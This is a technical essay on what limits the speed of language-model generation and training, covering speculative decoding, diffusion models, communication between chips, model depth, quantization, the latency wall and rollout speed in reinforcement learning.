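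Sah tested a two-token MTP drafter with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on one GPU with one request at a time. Rounds averaged 2.37 to 2.60 tokens out of a possible three, and generation was 1.91 to 2.19 times as fast. Those averages correspond to acceptance rates of 0.77 to 0.86 under Sah's formula.

A drafter can guess further ahead by running once per guess, as the one-layer Eagle-3 does, or by predicting all the positions in a single pass. *DFlash* (2026) uses a single pass, which makes long drafts quick to produce but the later guesses worse. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why with an example. If "of course" and "no problem" are both likely, a drafter that picks the two words independently may produce "of problem". DSpark, a design for DeepSeek, therefore adds a very small second stage that adjusts each guess to the one before it. The version in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*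 (2026) has three layers and guesses five tokens.

With live users, DSpark generated each stream 57 to 85% faster than DeepSeek's earlier one-token MTP did at the same total output. Part of this gain comes from checking fewer guesses when the servers are busy.

Published speedups for drafters are hard to compare. *DFlash* reports an average speedup of 4.9, 2.4 times the figure for Eagle-3. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares six drafters trained on the same data and run in the same software. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the gap between the highest and lowest speedup among four of them was 1.53, down from 4.60 in the original papers. With Qwen3-8B, DFlash's speedup averaged 3.0 over ten benchmarks, and the best combination of known techniques averaged 3.2.

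Zhou and colleagues also measured where the gains level off:

- **Unpredictable text.** Drafters like DFlash averaged 5.7 tokens per round on the more predictable half of the benchmarks and 3.3 on the other half. Checking 16 tokens per round instead of 8 added up to 20% more speed on the first half but at most 2.8% on the second.
- **Drafting time.** Extending Eagle-3's drafts from 7 steps to 15 made generation slower on both halves. *A Sparse Glimpse of the Whole* (2026) found the same on a summarisation task, where longer drafts cut Eagle-3's speedup from 2.24 to 1.83.
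- **Other users.** With 64 simultaneous requests, checking 8 tokens per round still gave a speedup of 1.4 to 1.5 for most drafters. Checking 16 gave roughly none.

Drafting time would matter more on a split model, where checking is faster. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the best combination took 1.78 ms to draft and about 7 ms to check. Taneja and colleagues measured only 1.43 ms for a pass of a similar-sized model on eight H200s. If drafting still took 1.78 ms, the average speedup would fall from 3.2 times to about 2.1 times.

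### Writing a whole block at once

Diffusion language models refine many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind describes in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), starts with a block of 256 random tokens. In each step, the model predicts all 256 positions together, the program keeps the predictions with low uncertainty, and the next step refines the rest. A block usually takes about 12 steps, plus one pass to add it to the KV cache, so the model generates about 20 tokens per pass.

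Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.8 billion weights per token. Each step processes a block of 256 tokens and takes 3.2 times as long as a pass for one token, partly because the block uses about 84 of the 128 experts in each layer, compared with eight for one token. If experts were chosen at random, the block would use nearly all 128, so tokens in the same block evidently share many experts.

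On one H100 with a single request, the diffusion model generates about 1,480 tokens per second, compared with 204 for the original model and 303 with MTP. But unlike speculative decoding, diffusion changes the output. The model chooses many tokens independently in the same step, so they can be inconsistent with each other. The table shows scores with step-by-step reasoning turned on, next to those of Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model of undisclosed size.

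| | Gemma 4 26B with MTP | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, in blocks | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 | 600 |

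On the AIME problems, retraining alone lowered the score by 4 points, and writing in blocks lowered it by another 15. On programming, most of the loss came from the retraining. Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 on two of the four tests, so diffusion models are not always worse at reasoning. But nobody outside the company knows Mercury 2's size, so outsiders can't tell how much quality was traded for speed. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) leaves open whether diffusion can make models more capable as well as faster, for instance by using more steps on each block.

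DiffusionGemma's advantage in total output disappears at around 32 simultaneous requests, because the chip no longer has idle arithmetic units.

For a model split across chips, producing 20 tokens per pass would cut the number of all-reduces per token by a factor of 20. Each all-reduce would carry much more data, so bandwidth would again matter more than latency. In a model as wide as Llama 3 70B, the vectors for 256 tokens total 4.2 MB, and a two-shot all-reduce over eight H100s would take about 16 microseconds just to send them. Adding 2.4 microseconds of start-up time and dividing by 20 gives a little under 1 microsecond per token, compared with about 2.4 when the model writes one token at a time.

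### Fewer all-reduces, or hidden ones

In a standard layer, the feed-forward block needs the attention block's output, so the chips have to add up their partial results after each block. Google's PaLM models used parallel attention instead, in which both blocks start from the same input:

output = input + attention(input) + feed-forward(input)

The chips can then add up both results in one all-reduce, which halves the number per layer.

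*Ladder-Residual* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) keeps both all-reduces but lets the chips compute during them. Each block receives the running total from one block earlier, without the result the chips are still adding up. The feed-forward block can therefore start while the all-reduce for attention is under way. The chips add the missing result to the total afterwards, so later blocks still get it. This works because each block changes the running total only slightly.

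Zhang and colleagues measured the speed of both designs using a 70-billion-weight model on eight H100s, with one request at a time. To compare quality, they trained smaller models on 100 billion tokens each and averaged their scores over six multiple-choice tests.

| Design | Gain in speed, 70B | Score, 1.2B | Score, 3.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 60.0 | 64.1 |
| Parallel attention | 22% | 58.8 | 63.0 |
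| Ladder Residual | 31% | 58.9 | 62.9 |
| No communication (unusable output) | 43% | | |

Ladder Residual recovers most of the time lost to communication but lowers the model's score by about one point. Using a somewhat larger model can make up for the lower score. A Ladder model with 4.5 billion weights scored 64.2 and still ran 28% faster than the standard model with 3.5 billion.

Operators can also convert an existing model. Zhang and colleagues converted the upper 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and retrained the model on 3 billion tokens. The converted model ran 21% faster, and its average score rose from 56.1 to 57.6, though the extra training may explain the rise. When they converted 20 layers, the score fell to 53.9.

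With more chips, parallel attention could overtake Ladder Residual, because each chip has less work to do during an all-reduce. For example, suppose Llama 3 70B runs at 8 bits on a rack of 72 GB200s, with all-reduces of 2.4 microseconds. Reading the weights takes 0.12 ms per token and the 160 all-reduces take 0.38 ms, for a speed of about 2,000 tokens per second. Ladder Residual could overlap the reading with the all-reduces but not shorten them, so the speed would reach 2,600 if the chips run one all-reduce at a time. Parallel attention would remove half the all-reduces and reach about 3,200.

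*Parallel Track Transformers* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Apple that divides the model into eight narrower transformers, one per GPU. These run side by side and combine their results only every few layers. If they do so every eight layers, a 48-layer model needs 6 all-reduces per token instead of 96.

The time per token still fell by only 2 to 12% in most tests of a 30-billion-weight model on eight H100s. With NVIDIA's serving software and short prompts, it fell from 6.63 to 5.91 ms, a saving of 8 microseconds for each all-reduce removed. Reading the weights at 16 bits would take about 2.3 ms, so most of the remaining time was probably other overhead.

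The separation seems to hurt larger models less. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a gap of eight layers cut a 6-billion-weight model's score from 56 to 36, but the 30-billion-weight model's score only from 63.0 to 61.5. Apple has used a mixture-of-experts version of this design in its cloud models.

Another approach reduces the data in each all-reduce. *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) describes models that sum only half of each vector across chips and leave the other half local to each chip. Models with 1 and 7 billion weights lost no significant accuracy. But the number of all-reduces stays the same, so a single stream would gain almost nothing because its messages are already tiny. The design is more useful in prefill and training.

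### Shallower and wider models

A model with fewer, wider layers can run faster. Every layer adds all-reduces and a fixed overhead that extra chips don't shorten, while extra width mostly adds weights, which can be split across the chips. By Erdil's approximation, a model with half the layers and the same number of weights would be about 1.6 times as fast at its best number of chips. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) likewise measured lower latency in wider, shallower models of the same size.

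*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom tested a shallower design for a mixture-of-experts model with 285 billion weights. The company compared a 60-layer version with a 45-layer version that had wider experts and used more of them per token. The 45-layer version took 10% less time per token on Huawei's Ascend chips, and training was about 10% faster. China Telecom chose this version and reports that it preserved quality, but the comparison gives figures only for speed.

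Other evidence on how depth affects quality is mixed. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model was consistently better than a 9-layer one with the same 1.01 billion weights. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 models with up to 7 billion weights and found that too many layers can also reduce quality. A 64-layer model did worse than a 32-layer one by 0.12 nats, so it typically gave the correct next token about 11% less probability. The deeper model had 7% fewer weights, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Fahim and Karim conclude that width should grow much faster than depth as models get larger.

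These results are compatible if quality peaks at a moderate depth, with nine layers too few for a small model and 64 too many for a medium-sized one. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025), NVIDIA's study of small models, found that deeper models were generally better for a given number of weights, with diminishing gains. For a given latency limit there was a best depth, which was lower when the limit was tighter. Removing a quarter of the layers from a deep model therefore seems to reduce quality only slightly, but nobody has shown that a frontier-sized model could work well with only a quarter of its usual depth.

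### Fewer bytes per token

Storing weights at lower precision reduces the time spent reading them from memory but leaves the number of all-reduces unchanged. Under Erdil's rule for top speed, each halving of precision raises speed by only 26%. His complete model gives similar gains for Llama 3 70B at the best-value settings, from 83 tokens per second at 16 bits to 99 at 8 bits and 122 at 4 bits.

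The effect is larger on a fixed number of chips, as long as reading takes most of the time. The next table assumes that each all-reduce takes 5.11 microseconds on eight H100s and 2.4 microseconds on the rack of 72 GB200s. It is again for Llama 3 70B with no other overhead.

| Weights | Eight H100s: speed | Share spent on all-reduces | 72 GB200s: speed | Share spent on all-reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
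| 16-bit | 160 | 13% | 1,600 | 61% |
| 8-bit | 290 | 24% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 4-bit | 470 | 38% | 2,250 | 86% |

Quantizing the model from 16 bits to 4 almost triples its speed in tokens per second on eight H100s but adds only about 40% on the rack. Making a mixture-of-experts model sparser also helps less on the rack, because a token that uses fewer experts still passes through every layer.

At long contexts, models can also read less of the KV cache. In simulations of the 285-billion-weight Xing 4 model with a 256,000-token context, attending only to selected earlier tokens cut the time per token by 21%.

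### Could these changes reach 10,000 tokens per second?

Davies and colleagues concluded that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require changes to models or algorithms. In theory, combining some of the changes above is enough. With 4-bit weights and parallel attention, Llama 3 70B on the 72 GB200s would take about 0.25 ms per pass. If speculative decoding then tripled the speed, as it did on average for Qwen3-8B, the stream would run at nearly 12,000 tokens per second.

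That calculation leaves out the fixed overhead in each layer. At the roughly 1.9 ms per pass estimated from the H200 measurements, the same combination would produce only about 1,400 tokens per second. The drafter would also have to finish in a small fraction of 0.25 ms, but the drafters Zhou and colleagues tested took more than 1 ms.

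## Do the same limits cap the speed of training?

Training text already exists, unlike the tokens of an answer, so the chips can process millions of tokens at once, as in prefill. Training therefore offers far more work to divide than generating a single stream does.

But training steps also have to run one after another. In each step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text (the forward pass). The chips then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would affect the errors (the backward pass). Finally, a program called the optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights. The next step can't start before then because it needs the updated weights.

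Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how many operations (single multiplications or additions) a training run could use if it had to finish in three months. They estimated that above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, chips would spend a growing share of their time waiting for data, and that above about 2 × 10³¹, no number of chips could finish in time. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

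### Less work per chip

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. According to DeepMind's Chinchilla study, a dense model makes the best use of a given amount of computation when it trains on about 20 tokens per weight. A run therefore takes about

6 × weights × (20 × weights) = 120 × weights²

operations. A model ten times as large needs a hundred times as many operations, and a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same three months. But if the batch stays the same size, each step has only ten times as much work, so each chip gets a tenth as much per step as before.

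A chip is less efficient on smaller pieces of work. To multiply two square matrices with d rows each, it performs about 2d³ operations and moves about 3d² numbers to or from memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. On an H100 with 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic and the data movement take equally long when d is about 900. With smaller matrices, the arithmetic units are idle some of the time while data moves to or from memory.

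The chips also have to exchange data with each other, and how much depends on how they divide the work:

- **Data parallelism:** Each copy of the model processes part of the batch. At the end of the step, an all-reduce combines the copies' gradients, so each copy receives about two numbers per weight.
- **Tensor parallelism:** The chips perform all-reduces inside every layer, as in decode, but in both the forward and the backward pass. The vectors of thousands of tokens make these all-reduces much larger.
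- **Pipeline parallelism:** Only the tokens' vectors cross from one group of layers to the next. The batch has to be cut into smaller pieces so that all the groups have work.

A simple pipeline with P stages and a batch cut into m pieces leaves the chips idle for (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m) of the time. With 8 stages and 32 pieces, that is 18%. Cutting the batch into more pieces reduces the idle time but makes the matrices smaller. A newer schedule removes the idle time with only 2P − 1 pieces by postponing some of the backward pass until a chip would otherwise be idle.

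Large training runs combine these methods because the number of chips is the product of the degrees of parallelism, while the traffic grows roughly with their sum. Falcon-180B, an open model, was trained on 4,096 GPUs with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism. Data parallelism alone would have needed 4,096 copies of the model, all exchanging gradients.

Tensor parallelism with square blocks has a further advantage at large scale, because its total traffic grows only with the square root of the number of chips. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph counted only traffic, the best way to use 16 times as many chips was to double both data and pipeline parallelism and quadruple tensor parallelism.

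### Where efficiency starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph then simulated complete training runs, searching for the fastest way to divide each model among the chips. They put the first threshold at the point where each GPU reaches less than 80% of the speed it could sustain alone. The results, in operations, were:

| Hardware | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
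| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speeds between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Shorter delays or faster links alone would help a dense model somewhat, but together they would raise the threshold more than a thousandfold. Faster arithmetic can lower the threshold. The older A100 had a slightly higher threshold for dense models than the H100, at 3 × 10²⁸, because arithmetic speed increased more than memory and link speeds between the two chips.

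The 72-GPU racks now on sale fall between the table's first and third rows, because NVLink connects only the GPUs inside each rack. Their GPUs also calculate faster than an H100, so the table doesn't show exactly how far the threshold has moved.

Larger runs are still possible beyond this point, but they waste more of the hardware. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. In the cube-root case, using eight times as many chips would halve utilisation, so the model would train four times as fast.

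Finishing a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations in three months would take about 2.6 million H100s at full 16-bit speed. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s.

### The latency wall

Past the second threshold, extra chips don't help at all. Each layer contains at least two matrix multiplications that have to follow one another in the forward pass, and two more in the backward pass. If each takes at least a certain time, including the exchange between chips, a step takes at least

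4 × layers × latency

A model trained on 20 tokens per weight needs 20 × weights ÷ batch steps, where the batch is in tokens. The time available for each step is therefore

training time × batch ÷ (20 × weights)

The minimum step time must not exceed the available time, which gives

weights ≤ training time × batch ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same analysis, works this out for 120 layers, a latency of 9 microseconds and a batch of 4 million tokens, the size used for Falcon-180B. Each step then takes at least 4.3 ms, so at most 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. That is enough to train a model with 360 trillion weights on about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Epoch AI rounds the model size to 400 trillion weights, which would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations to train.

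These delays hardly matter in training runs the size of Falcon-180B's, where a typical matrix multiplication took a GPU about a millisecond, over a hundred times the assumed latency.

The 9 microseconds include about 4.5 for starting and finishing a small matrix multiplication on an A100, which leaves a similar time for the exchange. That is more than enough inside one GB200 rack, where Shen and colleagues' all-reduce took only 2.4 microseconds on 64 GPUs. It is optimistic between servers, because the formula from NVIDIA's communication library gives 45 microseconds for 64 GPUs in eight servers. With that delay in every layer, the wall would fall to about 7 × 10²⁹ operations, since the largest possible run is inversely proportional to the square of the latency.

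Developers would probably run out of money before reaching these limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even 10³⁰ operations would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 H100 rental prices.

### How large can a batch be?

Batch size is the most important assumption in the analysis. In the simplified formulas for both thresholds, the maximum number of operations is proportional to

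(batch ÷ layers)²

so a batch ten times as large would move both a hundred times further away.

The problem with large batches is that they eventually stop helping. Each gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, and a larger sample makes it more accurate. Once the estimate is good enough, processing more text before each update is mostly a waste. Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018:

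progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch)

The noise scale is also the critical batch size. A batch of this size makes half the maximum progress. A batch four times as large makes 80% of the maximum, so it uses four times as many tokens for 1.6 times the progress.

Better models can use larger batches because their remaining errors are smaller, so it takes more text to tell which change would improve them. From this argument, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute, or the cube root of the number of weights.

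Other estimates are much more favourable. A few days before their paper appeared, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues published a scaling law in which the critical batch size is

17.75 × training tokens^0.47

For a run of 15 trillion tokens, this law gives a batch of about 28 million tokens, seven times the batch in Epoch AI's example. For a dense model at the first threshold, which would train on about 260 trillion tokens, it gives a batch of more than 100 million. Epoch AI reports that using the law in the full simulation raises the first threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰.

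Under a law from DeepSeek, the critical batch size grows with roughly the cube root of compute, which would move the first threshold to 3 × 10³³. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek had trained many of the models on more tokens per weight than the Chinchilla study recommends. Still, the threshold varies by five orders of magnitude depending on which law is right, so the analysis explains what limits training much better than it predicts where the limit lies.

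The optimiser also matters, because the critical batch size was estimated for ordinary methods, which use only the slope of the error. Second-order methods also estimate how the slope changes, which could make each step more productive and allow larger batches. For large models, the full calculation requires too much computation, and approximations can make training unstable. Muon, a newer optimiser, needs less computation because it adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole. The formula squares the useful batch size, so doubling it would change the result by a factor of four.

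### Depth, duration and data

A constant 120 layers would be unusually few for a model with 400 trillion weights. If depth grew as it did in the Chinchilla models, with an exponent of 0.27, the model would have about 770 layers. But if the batch also grew with the cube root of the number of weights, starting from Falcon's 4 million tokens, it would reach about 52 million. The batch would be 13 times as large and the model about six times as deep, so the two changes would partly cancel out, leaving the wall somewhat further away. This fits Epoch AI's estimate of about 7 × 10³¹ under its main assumptions.

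Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how shallow a model can be without losing quality. Fahim and Karim later found that width should grow much faster than depth. If that holds at this scale, it would make very large runs easier.

The three-month limit is a choice rather than a physical constraint. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Tripling the duration would triple the size of the largest possible model and raise the maximum number of operations ninefold, to about 2 × 10³².

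Training on more tokens per weight reduces the size of the largest possible training run. Companies often do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. The wall limits the number of steps, which limits the number of tokens to about 7 × 10¹⁵ in Epoch AI's example. At 100 tokens per weight instead of 20, the largest model would have a fifth as many weights, and training it would take a fifth as many operations.

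### Copies that synchronise less often

All these calculations assume that every copy of the model has the same weights at the start of each step. Low-communication training methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, drop this requirement. Several groups of chips each train their own copy on different text for tens or hundreds of steps. They then average the changes to their weights, and every group continues from the result.

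The saving is large when the groups are far apart. Suppose two data centres connected by a 1 terabit per second link train a model with a trillion weights. To average gradients at 16 bits, each site has to receive about 2 TB, which takes 16 seconds. If the sites do this after every step, they may spend more time on the transfer than on training, but doing it once every 500 steps adds an average of only about 0.03 seconds per step.

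Developers already train across several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* names Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained on multiple clusters. The developers may still have synchronised the clusters after every step, which is possible if the link between them is fast enough.

Averaging less often doesn't shorten each step, because the token vectors inside each group still have to pass through every layer, with all the exchanges that tensor parallelism requires. But the groups take their steps at the same time. If eight groups each use a batch of 4 million tokens, together they process 32 million in the time of one step, so the run needs an eighth as many steps in sequence. By the formula for the wall, this would allow 64 times as many operations.

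That gain is real only if the averaged model is as good as one that took all its steps in sequence. Models trained separately by different groups of chips drift apart, and averaging them can lose some of what they learned. Training with a very large batch involves much the same trade-off. Epoch AI's calculation deliberately excludes such methods by assuming that developers keep the normal sequence of updates.

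### Training runs in 2026

In November 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the first threshold in around three years, though its own figures imply slightly longer. Runs would have to grow 400-fold, from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁸ operations, which takes about four years if they grow four- to fivefold each year.

The largest training run Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the 2024 record but a fortieth of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million.

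Larger runs may exist. Willison (2026) quotes a stock-market filing showing that Grok 5 was already in training in May 2026, but the passage doesn't give the size of the run. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations to train, which would still be less than a tenth of the threshold.

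Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. According to backslashN, this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. The first threshold is at least 200 times higher than the number of operations used to train these models.

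The limits have not yet slowed training, and they are unlikely to by late 2027. If the largest runs grow fivefold each year from Grok 4's size, they will take more than two years to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. There is also no sign that utilisation is falling as runs grow. It rose by about 10% a year across the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, although such a small sample could easily miss a change among the largest runs.

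Developers had other reasons not to train the largest models they could. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies put much of their computing power into experiments to find better training methods. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish, now at Anthropic, likewise credits algorithms with much of the recent progress. Anthropic also postponed its next large run from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment.

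### Reinforcement learning has to wait for decode

Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which follows the initial training on text. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, but Radar Digital reports that their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure of text prediction doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

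In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a set of problems, and a program or another model scores them. The optimiser then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model has to generate each answer one token at a time before it can train on it, so the speed of a single stream also limits the speed of training.

The simplest method is synchronous, meaning that every update waits until the last answer is complete. The minimum time per update is then

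tokens in the longest answer × per-token latency + time for scoring and updating

*Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) deals with this wait. At the single-request speeds of its test system, an answer of 32,000 tokens would take about eight minutes on two GPUs and five minutes on eight. Five minutes is about 70,000 times the minimum step time of 4.3 ms in the latency-wall example.

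The next table shows how many updates would fit into three months if each had to wait for one 32,000-token answer and nothing else took time. The speeds in it include the 494 tokens per second that SemiAnalysis measured for GLM-5 and one close to Davies and colleagues' limit for Llama 3 70B on 128 chips.

| Stream speed (tokens per second) | Time for the longest answer | Updates in three months |
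|---|---|---|
| 65 (two GPUs) | 8.2 minutes | 16,000 |
| 104 (eight GPUs) | 5.1 minutes | 25,000 |
| 494 | 65 seconds | 120,000 |
| 2,000 | 16 seconds | 490,000 |

Extra copies of the model can generate more answers for each update, but they can't finish the longest one any sooner. As in ordinary training, adding more answers to the batch also brings diminishing returns beyond some point. If the model uses tools while it answers, running them adds more time.

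Long answers also leave chips idle. Most answers finish early, so near the end of each round a few long ones occupy hardware meant for hundreds. Splitting the model over more GPUs speeds up a lone request but can slow down a large batch, so the best layout changes during the round. A system can start with many small groups of GPUs and merge them into larger groups for the last answers.

Asynchronous training avoids most of the idle time. Some chips generate answers continuously, while others update the weights whenever enough answers have arrived. The generating chips periodically receive the latest weights. No chip has to wait for the longest answer to finish.

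The drawback is that some answers come from an outdated version of the model. An answer that was likely under the old weights may be unlikely under the new ones, so the update can push the model in the wrong direction. Developers correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, much as speculative decoding compares two models' probabilities. The correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ too much, so systems usually limit how old an answer may be.

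Stream speed still matters under such a limit. Suppose an answer takes five minutes and may be at most four updates old when it is complete. Updates must then be at least 77 seconds apart, or the system has to discard its longest answers. This is four times as fast as synchronous training, but doubling the stream speed would again halve the interval. Some systems instead load new weights partway through an answer and let the model continue. This avoids discarding answers, but different parts of an answer then come from different versions of the model, and the final score still arrives only after the last token.
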